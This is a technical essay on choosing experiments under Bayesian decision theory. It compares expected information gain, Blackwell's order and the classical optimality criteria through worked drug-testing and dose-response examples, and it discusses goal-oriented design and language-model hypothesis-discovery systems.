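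Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, give the general condition for cases like this, where someone else applies a fixed rule to the posterior. More information never hurts the experimenter if and only if the experimenter's expected loss under that rule is a concave function of the posterior, meaning that the loss at an average of two posteriors is never lower than the average of their losses. The agency's rule fails this condition. For any rule that fails, no measure of uncertainty can rank experiments correctly for the experimenter, because every such measure ranks the more informative of two experiments higher whenever Blackwell's order can compare them. An auction organizer also doesn't always want buyers to learn more, because better-informed buyers may keep more of the gains from trade.

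The other exception concerns attitudes to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. On her theory, the person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by, for example, the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply this to a lottery with 100 tickets. A safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If each dollar is equally valuable, the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about 990, so the person takes the safe one.

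Suppose the person can find out, at no cost, whether their ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so they will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the risky option. Before they find out, they value that option less than the safe one, so they decline the information. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that on this theory, avoiding evidence can be right even for someone whose only aim is to have accurate beliefs. They leave open whether this counts against the theory or in favor of sometimes avoiding evidence. A person who could commit to a plan would avoid the problem, because they could look and still take the safe option.

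Blackwell's order holds for every goal, but it assumes that the people using it maximize expected utility and choose for themselves how to act after the experiment.

### Measures of uncertainty and the decisions behind them

Since Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked, most experimenters use a measure that gives every experiment a number. In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot defined a measure of uncertainty as a quantity that no experiment increases on average. Entropy and variance both have this property. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the truth in some decision problem. A measure is valid in this sense if and only if it is concave and equals zero when the truth is certain. They regard this as a restatement of a known result.

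Frankel and Kamenica's main contribution concerns how to measure the information in a single piece of news. They prove that no decision problem values news by how far it moves the probability, because the total distance depends on the order in which the news arrives. Test A moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.84 or 0.16, a distance of 0.34. If someone then reveals the truth, the probability moves by another 0.27 on average, for a total of 0.61. Revealing the truth at the start moves it by only 0.5. Measuring by distance treats each piece of news as if the decision maker's threshold were at the current probability, so the threshold moves after each result. Squared distance avoids this problem, since the average total is 0.25 whether the truth is revealed at the start or after test A.

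For yes-or-no questions, Frankel and Kamenica also prove that every decision problem is equivalent to a weighted collection of threshold problems like the regulators'. One of their examples, which has three possible acts, is equivalent to two threshold problems, with thresholds at 8/17 and 4/7, and the lower one has more than twice the weight. Their proof also gives the weights that produce EIG. These add up to infinity, so no population of decision makers with equal stakes has EIG as its average value of information.

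Any complete ranking must put Test A first, put Test B first or call them equal. Test B is better for regulators who lose more than 150 by approving a dud, while Test A is better for those who lose between about 19 and 150. (Below 19, neither test is worth anything.) Calling the tests equal is wrong for both groups. A complete ranking therefore gives some decisions more weight than others.

People can use the ranking without facing those decisions or caring about them. An astronomer who chooses observations by EIG gives most weight to decisions that require near-certainty, but may never make such a decision. Someone's choices also need not reflect a single decision problem. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes choices among experiments that are consistent with considering several decision problems and judging each experiment by its value in the problem where it helps least.

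Fixing the weights doesn't settle the ranking of every pair of experiments, because EIG also depends on the prior. If the drug works with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, Test A has an EIG of 0.242 bits and Test B has 0.222, so the ranking reverses. Lindley used his measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to priors, but that method cannot rank these two. Feldman notes in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* that any fixed measure of uncertainty gives only a partial order of experiments if the order has to hold for every prior.

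### Investors who fear ruin

*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) identifies a class of investors for whom entropy gives the right ranking. Their utility falls without limit as their wealth approaches zero, and they become no more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they grow richer. None of the investments available to them has a positive expected return at the prior, so they keep their money unless they get new information. Experiment X dominates experiment Y if, at every price at which all such investors would turn down X, they would all turn down Y as well. The paper proves that X dominates Y exactly when X's EIG is at least as high as Y's.

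The proof uses an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth and who can make every allowed investment. If this investor turns down an experiment at some price, so does everyone else with the same wealth. This investor will pay at most a fraction 1 − 2^(−EIG) of their wealth, which is 22% for Test A and 24% for Test B.

The result gives entropy an economic meaning, but it does not show that all these investors would rank experiments by EIG. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 1,000 can only take or leave a single bet, which wins 100 if the drug works and loses 100 if it doesn't. This investor belongs to the class, but would pay about 32 for Test A and only 29 for Test B. When the bet is this small, Test A's 16% chance of being wrong after a positive result matters less than the chance to bet more often. The theorem ranks experiments by the highest price that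 anyone in the class would pay, which puts Test B first. The regulators are outside the class because they maximize expected payoff and are not averse to ruin.

Cabrales and colleagues also prove that any ranking of this kind must depend on the prior. Investors who start with different beliefs may need different information, even if they are otherwise alike.

### EIG as a default

EIG can still be a reasonable choice for a laboratory that doesn't know how others will use its results. The laboratory cannot ask future users for their losses, and even when the losses are known, decision-theoretic methods can be difficult to implement, as *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) notes about sampling design. EIG is also consistent with Blackwell's order, since a garbling never has a higher EIG than the original experiment. It also assigns a positive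 value to any experiment whose result bears on the question. A regulator who loses 600 by approving a dud would cancel Test A as worthless, but a laboratory that ranks tests by EIG would still give it some value, and other regulators could use it.

These are good reasons to prefer EIG to the payoffs of one arbitrary user, but they also support using the drop in variance, which favors Test A.

A cautious laboratory might instead ask how much worse off the wrong test could leave a regulator. Suppose it knows that approving a good drug gains 100 but doesn't know the loss from approving a dud. Test B then leaves a regulator at most 8.8 worse off than Test A would, while Test A can leave a regulator as much as 30 worse off than Test B would. The cautious choice is therefore Test B, which is also the choice under EIG. But if the laboratory knows that a dud loses 100 and doesn't know the gain from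 a good drug, Test A leaves a regulator at most 5.7 worse off, while Test B can leave one 22 worse off. The cautious choice depends on which payoff is unknown, so even a laboratory that knows very little about the regulators has to use what it does know.

Iqbal and Rainforth propose that the experimenter openly list the rules that later users might apply, then choose the experiment that minimizes either the average loss or the worst one. The average weights each rule by how many people use it and, if the experimenter wishes, by how much the experimenter cares about their actions. This method takes more work than EIG, and the list may leave out the people who end up using the data. But unlike EIG, it allows for users who don't act on the data as the experimenter would, and such users are likely when a laboratory publishes its data for strangers.

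Another approach is to avoid ranking experiments by a single number. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a paper on training people in medical classification, recommends comparing the full distributions of beliefs across the range of thresholds at which doctors might intervene. For the drug, this would mean showing regulators which test is better at each approval threshold. Regulators who can order their own tests could then choose for themselves, but a laboratory that can afford only one test for all of them would still have to decide whose thresholds matter most.

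## What the classical design criteria each count as a loss

Tests A and B answer a yes-or-no question. Many experiments instead estimate several numbers at once, and getting a better estimate of one may mean accepting a poorer estimate of another. Statisticians have several standard criteria for this trade-off, known by the letters D, A, c, E, G and I. Each summarizes an experiment's estimation errors as a single number.

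### Two ways to study a dose

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and its effect changes in a straight line with the dose between 10 and 30 milligrams. Let x be the dose on a scale where 10 mg is −1, 20 mg is 0 and 30 mg is 1. A measurement at dose x gives

y = θ₁ + θ₂x + error

θ₁, the level, is the effect at 20 mg, and θ₂, the slope, is the extra effect of another 10 mg. The model is linear because y is a sum of the unknowns, each multiplied by a known number. The errors are independent and have the same variance, σ², which is 2 in this example.

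The information matrix M adds up what the measurements reveal about the unknowns. With f(x) = (1, x), it is

M = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ

If the doses balance around 20 mg, M has only two nonzero entries. The first, the information about the level, is the number of measurements divided by σ². The second, the information about the slope, is the sum of the x² values divided by σ². The inverse, M⁻¹, contains the variances of the least-squares estimates.

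Design 1 takes 18 measurements at 20 mg, one at 10 mg and one at 30 mg, so its information matrix is diag(10, 1), meaning 10 for the level and 1 for the slope. Design 2 takes three measurements at 10 mg and three at 30 mg, which gives diag(3, 3). The two designs cost the same, because the pharmacy has to make up the 10 and 30 mg doses specially, and a measurement at either costs 4.5 times as much as one at 20 mg.

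| Criterion | Formula | What it measures | Design 1 | Design 2 | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | maximize det M | volume of the confidence region (smaller when det M is larger) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| A | minimize tr M⁻¹ | sum of the variances | 1.1 | 0.667 | 2 |
| c | minimize cᵀM⁻¹c | variance of one chosen combination, here the level | 0.1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| E | minimize the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | variance in the worst direction | 1 | 0.333 | 2 |
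| G | minimize the maximum over x of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) | variance of the worst prediction | 1.1 | 0.667 | 2 |
| I | minimize the average over x of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) | average variance of the predictions | 0.433 | 0.444 | 1 |

For matrices like these, the determinant (det) is the product of the two entries, the trace (tr) is their sum, and the largest eigenvalue is the larger entry.

D suits an experimenter who wants to narrow down the level and slope jointly. The pairs of values that fit the data form an ellipse, and its area is about 5% smaller with Design 1. A suits someone who wants good estimates of both numbers and cares about the squared error in each. The c criterion, with c = (1, 0), suits a doctor who only prescribes 20 mg and so needs only the level. E suits someone who will need some combination of the level and slope but doesn't yet know which. It minimizes the largest variance among the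 estimates of all combinations of a fixed length.

The G and I criteria are for people who want to predict the drug's effect at various doses. G scores a design by its worst prediction at any dose, which here is at 10 and 30 mg. The I criterion averages over the doses, so it depends on how often each dose will matter. If every dose from 10 to 30 mg is equally likely, Design 1 is slightly better. If half the patients will take 20 mg and the rest 10 or 30 mg, the average is 0.6 for Design 1 and 0.5 for Design 2, so Design 2 is better.

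The criteria can rank the designs differently because Design 1 is more informative about the level and Design 2 about the slope. If one design were more informative about both, it would rank higher on all six criteria.

### Units as hidden weights

The slope in this example is the change in effect per 10 mg. A colleague might state it per milligram instead, which divides every value of the slope by 10 and its variance by 100. The sum of the variances becomes 0.11 for Design 1 and 0.337 for Design 2, so Design 1 is now better under A. The ranking under E also reverses, even though the drug and the measurements are the same.

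A adds squared errors in different quantities, so the units determine how much an error in one counts against an error in the other. An error of 1 in the slope counts as much as an error of 1 in the level when the slope is per 10 mg, but the same real error counts only a hundredth as much when the slope is per milligram. Anyone who uses A without choosing the weights accepts whatever weights the units imply. The general form of the criterion makes the weights explicit, as a matrix that multiplies M⁻¹ before taking the trace.

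D doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit multiplies both determinants by 100, to 1,000 and 900, which doesn't change their ranking. Huan and colleagues regard this invariance as a useful distinguishing feature of D. In this example, the change of unit doesn't affect G or I either, because they concern the predicted effect on blood pressure, which is the same whatever unit the slope is in.

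### EIG as Bayesian D-optimality

A Bayesian also has prior information about the level and slope. Suppose the prior is normal, with a variance of 1 for each and no correlation between them, and the measurement errors are normal too. Let R be the inverse of the prior covariance matrix, here diag(1, 1). The posterior covariance matrix is then (M + R)⁻¹. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant, so subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy gives

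EIG = ½ log₂[det(M + R) / det R]

The design doesn't affect R, so the experiment with the highest EIG is the one with the largest det(M + R). Statisticians call this criterion Bayesian D-optimality. With a vague prior or a lot of data, R matters little, and the criterion approaches ordinary D-optimality.

For Design 1, M + R is diag(11, 2), with determinant 22, and the EIG is 2.23 bits. For Design 2, M + R is diag(4, 4), with determinant 16, and the EIG is 2 bits. Design 1 yields 1.73 bits about the level and 0.5 about the slope, while Design 2 yields 1 bit about each. EIG adds these up without regard to which parameter they concern, so halving the standard deviation of either the slope or the level counts as 1 bit.

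Because of this indifference, ranking designs by EIG means accepting a doubling of the slope's posterior variance whenever the level's posterior variance falls by more than half. Patients deciding whether to move from 20 to 30 mg would find that a bad trade-off, because only the slope matters to them. Giving the slope a larger weight or a different unit would not make EIG favor it, since any such factor cancels. They would have to drop the level from the target quantity. Design 2 would then have the higher EIG, at 1 bit compared with 0.5.

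The experimenter's prior knowledge does affect the ranking. If earlier work has reduced the variance of the level to 0.1, R becomes diag(10, 1), and the EIG is 1 bit for Design 1 and 1.19 bits for Design 2. EIG ranks Design 2 higher because there is more left to learn about the slope, which may be unrelated to how much anyone needs to know it.

This indifference can make the comparisons in a clinical trial less precise. Chaloner and Verdinelli consider experiments that compare several new treatments with one standard treatment, the control. Suppose there are nine new treatments, 120 patients and little prior information. D assigns 12 patients to each of the ten groups. A, applied to the nine differences between the new treatments and the control, assigns 30 patients to the control and 10 to each new treatment, because every comparison uses the control. The variance of each comparison is 25%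 higher under D's equal split than under A's allocation. If the experimenters already know the control's effect precisely, both criteria may assign no patients to the control. Chaloner and Verdinelli admit that some people would say this is "not even an experiment".

### Which losses lead to which criteria

Chaloner and Verdinelli's main achievement was to express these criteria as expected utilities, so that a statistician can ask what each one assumes about the purpose of an experiment. Maximizing EIG leads to Bayesian D-optimality. Minimizing the expected squared error of the parameter estimates, with weights the experimenter chooses, leads to Bayesian A-optimality. The special case of estimating a single linear combination of the parameters is c-optimality.

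Different losses can lead to the same criterion, however. Chaloner and Verdinelli describe two other utilities that lead to D in the same model. One is a quadratic score for a reported probability density, and the other depends only on whether an estimate falls within a tiny distance of the truth. Both agree with EIG because they depend on the height of the posterior's peak, which the determinant fixes when the posterior is normal. Replacing the log score with a quadratic score reversed the ranking of Tests A and B, but in the linear model with normal errors the two scores lead to the same design. Squared error in the estimates can still lead to a different one.

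Chaloner and Verdinelli found no utility function corresponding to E or G. The general formula averages over what is uncertain, while E and G are based on the worst case. Both still involve a judgement about which errors matter, but not one that someone maximizing expected utility would make.

None of the six criteria depends on whether the drug's effect is large or small. In this model the posterior variances are the same whatever the measurements are, so an experimenter who hopes for a large effect and one who hopes for none choose the same design. Chaloner and Verdinelli contrast this with a criterion that Verdinelli and Kadane proposed in 1992, which adds the expected total response to the information gained. Under that criterion, if the experimenter expects the new treatments to do much worse than the control, the best design leaves them out. The 1992 criterion therefore includes a preference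 over states of the world, the third sense of "goal", while D, A, c, E, G and I include only a judgement about errors, which belongs to the second sense.

### When two purposes agree

G is the oldest of these criteria. The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith used it in her doctoral research in London, before it had a name. Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, asked how to place a limited number of observations so that they give "the maximum amount of knowledge". She had to define knowledge first, and she took it to be the values of the fitted curve within the range of the observations. Since greater accuracy in one part of the curve usually means less in another, she looked for the design with the lowest maximum standard deviation. A later section finds the best designs for estimating each constant of a straight line or a quadratic curve separately,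 a different purpose that corresponds to the c criterion.

Smith worked out the best designs for polynomials up to the sixth degree. When all measurements are equally accurate, each design divides them equally among as many values of x as the polynomial has coefficients. For a straight line, half the measurements go at each end of the range, and for a quadratic, a third go at each end and a third in the middle.

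Statisticians largely ignored this work for the next 40 years, as Lohr recounts in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*. In 1943 Abraham Wald introduced a formal measure of a design's efficiency. According to Huan and colleagues, he used it to explain the success of Latin squares, field layouts in which each treatment appears once in every row and column. Jack Kiefer began naming the criteria by letters in 1958. He published more than 45 works on optimal design, according to Amstat News' *Jack Carl Kiefer* (2020).

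Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* that D and G have the same best designs. Their theorem assumes that the number of measurements is fixed, that the measurements have equal variances, and that the experimenter can assign any share of them to each dose, including fractions of a measurement.

To prove this, let k be the number of coefficients and let d(x) be the variance of the prediction at x, in units of σ² divided by the number of measurements. The average of d(x) over the measurements in the design is always k, so the worst prediction can't have a variance below k. (Smith had already proved this bound for polynomials.) Suppose the experimenter moves a small share of the measurements to some dose x. The logarithm of det M changes at the rate d(x) − k. If the design is the best by D, no such move can increase the determinant, so d(x) is at most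 k at every dose. The worst prediction therefore has a variance of exactly k, the lowest possible. The converse holds because log det M is concave, so a design that no small move can improve is the best overall.

An experimenter who wants to narrow down the coefficients and one who fears a bad prediction can therefore use the same design. *Two More Criteria Equivalent to D-Optimality of Designs* (Kiefer, 1962) adds two equivalent criteria based on regret, again for estimating the whole curve. D-optimality therefore serves several purposes at once, which is a good argument for using it.

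D and G are guaranteed to agree only on the best design, and only under the theorem's assumptions. In the dose example, D ranked Design 1 higher, while G ranked Design 2 higher. The theorem allows this because it compares designs with the same number of measurements, and these have 20 and 6. The criteria can also disagree because each point must get a whole number of measurements. With three equally expensive measurements of a straight line, the best design by D puts two at one end and one at the other. The best design by G puts one at each end and one in the middle, which reduces the variance of the worst prediction from σ² to 0.83σ².

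For a straight line with equal costs and an even number of measurements, putting half at each end is best by all six criteria, since no other design is more informative about either the level or the slope. For a quadratic curve, the best design does depend on the purpose. Suppose an experimenter has 60 measurements to divide among 10, 20 and 30 mg, with x again running from −1 to 1. D and G assign 20 to each dose, A and I assign 30 to the middle and 15 to each end, and E assigns 36 to the middle and 12 to each end. The average variance of the predictions is 12.5% higher under the D design than under the I design, but the variance of the worst prediction is a third higher under the I design. An experimenter who wants to estimate the whole curve still has to decide whether the average or the worst error matters more.

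### Criteria chosen for convenience

A statistician could object that this reads too much into a formula, because people often choose a criterion for reasons unrelated to which errors matter. Few people who use D have wanted to minimize the volume of an ellipsoid. They often choose it because it doesn't depend on units, or because the equivalence theorem gives an easy way to check that a design is optimal. Chaloner and Verdinelli find A appealing partly because, under a standard prior, the best design is the same whether or not the experimenter knows the error variance.

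The objection is right about motives, but the motive doesn't change the design's consequences. In the trial with nine new treatments, the comparisons with the control are 25% more variable under D, even if the statistician chose D only because the software offered it. Overstall observes that the utility should ideally represent the aim of the experiment, but that people often pick one from a few defaults.

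A criterion that sounds harmless can imply a loss that nobody would accept. "Maximize the total information" sounds much like "minimize the total variance", but the first maximizes tr M, while the second is the A criterion, which minimizes tr M⁻¹. tr M is 11 for Design 1 and 6 for Design 2. Spending the whole budget on 27 measurements at 20 mg raises it to 13.5, but those measurements can't estimate the slope. Maximizing tr M is again maximizing expected Fisher information gain, which can appeal to experimenters because it is easy to compute. In one of Overstall's examples, an experimenter controls four variables and has to estimate five parameters, but the designs that are best by this criterion use at most two combinations of settings, too few to identify all five parameters.

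All six criteria, even the better ones, measure errors on the assumption that the model is correct, so a design scores no higher for being able to show that the model is wrong. Putting half the measurements at each end of the range is the best design for a straight line, but it can't show whether the relationship is curved. Smith saw this in 1918, and she also studied designs that spread the observations evenly over the range and added clusters at both ends. She accepted some loss of precision so that the experimenter could check the shape of the curve.

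## Choosing the hypotheses and the quantities to learn about

An experimenter who spreads out the doses to check for curvature has a different target quantity from one who wants to learn only the level and the slope. The choice of target matters just as much for Tests A and B, where the target so far has been whether the drug works.

Suppose the body clears the drug through either the liver or the kidneys. Each pathway has a probability of 0.5, and which one it is has nothing to do with whether the drug works. Test C identifies the pathway with certainty and costs the same as Tests A and B.

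| Target quantity | EIG of Test A | EIG of Test B | EIG of Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the drug works | 0.366 | 0.396 | 0 |
| How the body clears it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both questions together | 0.366 | 0.396 | 1 |

Test C is the best test for learning as much as possible about everything unknown, but it is worthless for learning whether the drug works. The tests, probabilities and formula are the same in every row.

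The last row leaves nothing out, but it isn't neutral, because EIG gives a bit about either question the same weight, as it did with the level and the slope. A test that settled ten trivial fifty-fifty questions would therefore score higher than every possible test of whether the drug works. If a laboratory instead gave the two questions different weights, Test B would overtake Test C once a bit about whether the drug works counted for about 2.5 times as much as a bit about clearance.

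### Renaming possibilities and changing the question

These changes of rank don't come from the words we use for the unknowns. We could number the four combinations of working or failing and liver or kidneys from 1 to 4, and every EIG in the last row would stay the same. A pharmacologist can describe how fast the body clears a drug by a rate or by a half-life, and because each determines the other, an experiment is equally informative about both. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, state the general rule. If z is a quantity that depends on the unknowns θ, and x is the outcome, then

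I(z; x) ≤ I(θ; x)

where I is mutual information. The two sides are equal if each value of z corresponds to exactly one value of θ. Going from both questions to the first one merges four possibilities into two, and this erases the only distinction that Test C can make.

How someone divides up the possibilities can still matter through the prior. Suppose a statistician lists three hypotheses: the drug works and the liver clears it, the drug works and the kidneys clear it, and the drug fails. With no reason to favor any of them, the statistician gives each a probability of 1/3. The probability that the drug works is then 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the EIG about whether it works becomes 0.328 bits for Test A and 0.324 bits for Test B. The longer list reverses the order of the two tests, though the difference is tiny.

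### Methods that make the target explicit

In 1992 the physicist David MacKay, in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, considered a program that fits a curve to data and can ask for one more measurement. The program could seek information about all the parameters of the curve, or only about the curve's values in a region of interest. If everything is approximately normal, the information that a measurement at x gives about the region is

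gain(x) = average over u of −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

where u runs over points in the region and ρ is the correlation between the measurement at x and the curve's value at u. A measurement that is uncorrelated with every point of interest has a gain of 0, however much it reveals about the rest of the curve.

The two designs for studying a blood-pressure drug show how the choice of region affects which design is better. With the same normal priors as before, Design 2 yields 1 bit about the drug's effect at any dose. Design 1 yields 1.73 bits about the effect at 20 mg but only 0.88 bits about the effect at 30 mg. Design 1 is therefore better for predicting the effect at doses between about 12 and 28 mg, and Design 2 at doses outside that range. For a single dose, Bayesian c-optimality gives the same ranking.

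Engineers often face this problem with far more parameters. *Goal-Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments for Large-Scale Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (Attia, Alexanderian and Saibaba, 2018) considers where to put sensors to trace a contaminant spreading through a fluid. The target is a linear function of the parameters, z = Pθ, where the matrix P maps the parameters to the quantities the engineer wants to predict. If Σ is the posterior covariance of the parameters, the posterior covariance of the target is PΣPᵀ. Minimizing its determinant or trace gives goal-oriented versions of D- and A-optimality.

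Zhong and colleagues extend the idea to targets that depend nonlinearly on the parameters. For each design, their method simulates possible data, draws parameter values from the posterior and calculates the prediction that each value implies. It then measures how much the data changed the predictions and averages this over the simulated data. They compared this method with ordinary EIG about the parameters on several test problems, including one that uses sensors to locate the source of a substance carried by a flow. They stress that the two approaches can lead to very different designs.

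*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a more extreme divergence. Suppose we want to predict a smooth curve between 0 and 1 but measure it at M, 2M, 3M, up to M². As M grows, the information we gain about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information we gain about the part between 0 and 1 goes to zero. Even with M = 4, the four measurements give about 2 bits about the curve but less than a hundred-millionth of a bit about its value at 1, the point of interest closest to the measurements.

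Bickford Smith and colleagues propose choosing measurements by their expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

Here y is the measurement at x, and y* is the unknown result at a future point x*. The average weights each future point by its probability of coming up, so the user has to say where predictions will matter. MacKay's criterion is an early version of this, as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) acknowledges. For curves with a Gaussian-process prior, a standard prior for smooth functions, the formula is simpler because a measurement's value doesn't affect how much it reduces uncertainty. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses this simpler version.

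Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on classification tasks in which a program chooses the examples that people should label. In an artificial task with 100,000 examples to choose from and a budget of 50 labels, choosing by information about the parameters gave less accurate classifiers than choosing at random. Under the parameter criterion, the program kept picking examples at the far edges of the data, which rarely come up. EPIG did much better than either method. On three standard datasets, with two kinds of model, EPIG matched or beat the parameter criterion. Its advantage was greatest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the examples available for labeling included all ten digits. EPIG also did well when the program had no information about future examples and assumed they would resemble the ones available for labeling.

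These comparisons scored every method by the accuracy of its predictions, so aiming at predictions unsurprisingly helped. A scientist who wants to learn the parameters themselves would score the methods differently, and Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that this goal is common in statistics. Their results show how much worse a method can perform when its formula targets something other than what the user wants to learn.

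Naming "the predictions" as the target is also incomplete, because they can be considered one at a time or jointly. Suppose two unrelated drugs each work with probability 0.5, and a test shows only whether both work or both fail, as opposed to just one working. The test yields 0 bits about either drug alone but 1 bit about the pair. A criterion that averages over single predictions, as EPIG does, would give this test a score of zero, while a joint criterion would give it 1 bit. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* also examines a joint criterion, which starts from the information about the parameters and subtracts the part that would remain unknown even after someone had labeled the whole test set.

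### Possibilities missing from the list

Choosing a target requires a hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which the experimenter gives some probability. Huan and colleagues say that any design problem has two essential ingredients, an experiment and a mathematical model. Discoveries that the model rules out add nothing to an experiment's score under EIG or the classical criteria.

Laboratories routinely run an assay on plain water to check that it comes out negative. If the only listed hypotheses are that the drug works and that it doesn't, both predict a negative result with certainty, so the expected information gain of this control is 0. The control is meant to catch a faulty assay, but none of the listed hypotheses is that the assay is faulty. If the water did test positive, Bayes' theorem couldn't update the probabilities of the hypotheses, because it would require dividing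 by zero.

Adding one possibility can also change the ranking of ordinary experiments. Suppose a researcher can take 60 equally expensive measurements of the blood-pressure drug, with the same priors and error variance as before. One design has 30 measurements at 10 mg and 30 at 30 mg, and another has 20 at each of 10, 20 and 30 mg. If the effect must follow a straight line, the first design yields 4.95 bits and the second 4.67. If the line may bend, and the amount of curvature also has a prior variance of 1, the first yields 5.44 bits and the second 6.18.

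Calculating EIG requires a probability for each outcome under every hypothesis. "Something else" doesn't imply any particular probabilities, so adding it to the list means inventing them. That turns it into another specific hypothesis, and the EIG depends on the invented numbers. Suppose the laboratory gives "something else" a probability of 0.1. The EIG of the control is 0.19 bits if we assume that water would test positive half the time under that hypothesis, but 0.03 bits if we assume that it would test positive one time in ten.

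A different remedy is to keep the list but distrust its probabilities. Against the imaginary opponent in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, the experimenter's best response is to weaken the evidence when updating:

p(h | x) ∝ p(h) · p(x | h)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. An α of 1 gives Bayes' theorem and ordinary EIG. As α approaches 0, the robust value of every experiment falls to 0, so an experimenter who trusted the model not at all would have no reason to prefer any test. With α = 0.5, a positive result from Test A raises the probability that the drug works to 0.70 instead of 0.84. The robust information is 0.21 bits for Test A and 0.29 for Test B.

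Test B's lead grows because the opponent can't make a dud test positive. The paper limits the opponent's changes to the model by their relative entropy, which is infinite if the opponent allows an outcome that the original model rules out. For the same reason, the robust value of testing water is still 0. The method protects against somewhat wrong probabilities but not against possibilities that nobody listed. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing data, which the paper compares to choosing a prior.

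### Adding hypotheses during the research

Scientists usually deal with missing hypotheses by thinking of new ones when the old ones fail. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) automates this with a language model. The system keeps a pool of candidate models, such as formulas for the speed of a chemical reaction, and weights them by how well they explain the data. It chooses each experiment by how much the candidates' predictions differ, a quick approximation to EIG. If the best candidate's errors exceed a set threshold, the language model uses the data to propose new candidates.

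The main test used 57 simulated reactions, each depending on up to seven conditions such as temperature and acidity. The system started with three measurements and nine textbook formulas. For 48 of the reactions, the true formula was not among the nine. On those, after 15 measurements, letting the language model add formulas raised the share of runs that met the accuracy standard by about 40 percentage points and cut the typical squared error to about a twenty-eighth. On the other nine reactions, the system met the standard every time with or without new formulas. In a smaller comparison, choosing experiments by disagreement cut the error to about a third of what random experiments gave.

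The language model suggested some of the new formulas at the start, so the gain from new formulas doesn't measure the value of adding hypotheses later. But it does show how much the list of hypotheses matters. With only the nine textbook formulas, the system could keep choosing informative experiments, but they were informative only about which of the nine fitted best.

New hypotheses also enter this system from outside the calculation of EIG. The probabilities in the pool always add up to 1, with nothing set aside for formulas that haven't been proposed. An experiment's EIG therefore leaves out the chance that the result will discredit the whole pool, although such a result would do the most to improve the pool. A false formula that predicts well enough never triggers a search for alternatives. The threshold is a setting, and the alternatives are limited to what a language model proposes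 when given the data.

Murphy also points out that the system is meant to forecast the results of new experiments, but it chooses experiments that help to identify the right model. If two models make the same forecasts for all the conditions that matter, nobody needs to tell them apart. Murphy derives a criterion that targets the forecasts directly, much as EPIG does, and leaves testing it to future work.

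### Surprise as the target

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for whatever is most surprising. The paper presents this as "goal-free exploration", in contrast to systems that need a research question. The user supplies a dataset, and nobody runs new laboratory experiments. A group of language-model agents proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, interprets the result and moves on to the next hypothesis.

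To measure surprise, the system asks the language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and another 30 times after showing it the result. The share of yes answers in the first 30 gives a distribution for the model's belief before the test, and all 60 answers give the distribution afterwards. The surprise is the relative entropy between the two distributions. For an ideal Bayesian, this quantity averaged over possible results is the EIG, but the system rewards the shift that actually happened. A model with confident false beliefs can therefore receive a higher reward than a well-informed one.

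In the original version, a result counted as a surprise only if the average belief reached or crossed 0.5. This rule can miss a large shift and count a small one. If all 30 answers are yes before the test and only one is yes afterwards, the average belief falls from 0.97 to 0.52, and the result isn't counted as a surprise. But it is counted if the number of yes answers goes from 16 to 13, which lowers the average only from 0.53 to 0.48. A revision in February 2026 replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the size of the shift.

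The system uses these rewards to decide which lines of inquiry to extend, balancing lines that have produced surprises against lines it has hardly explored. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each, this strategy found 5–29% more surprises than the other search strategies Agarwal and colleagues tried. All the strategies pursued the same reward, so the gain shows that the search is efficient, but not that surprise is worth pursuing.

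The human ratings are more direct evidence on that. Hypotheses from four of the datasets were each rated by three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field. About 67% of the discoveries the system made by pursuing shifts in the language model's beliefs surprised the raters. When it instead pursued whatever the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively. The model's shifts in belief are evidently a much better guide to human surprise than its opinions.

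The raters also scored how interesting and how useful the hypotheses were, and pursuing surprise made almost no difference to either score. Usefulness averaged 0.79 when the reward was surprise and between 0.78 and 0.80 for the other three rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Another explanation is that surprise and usefulness are different targets, so pursuing surprise is unlikely to make hypotheses much more useful.

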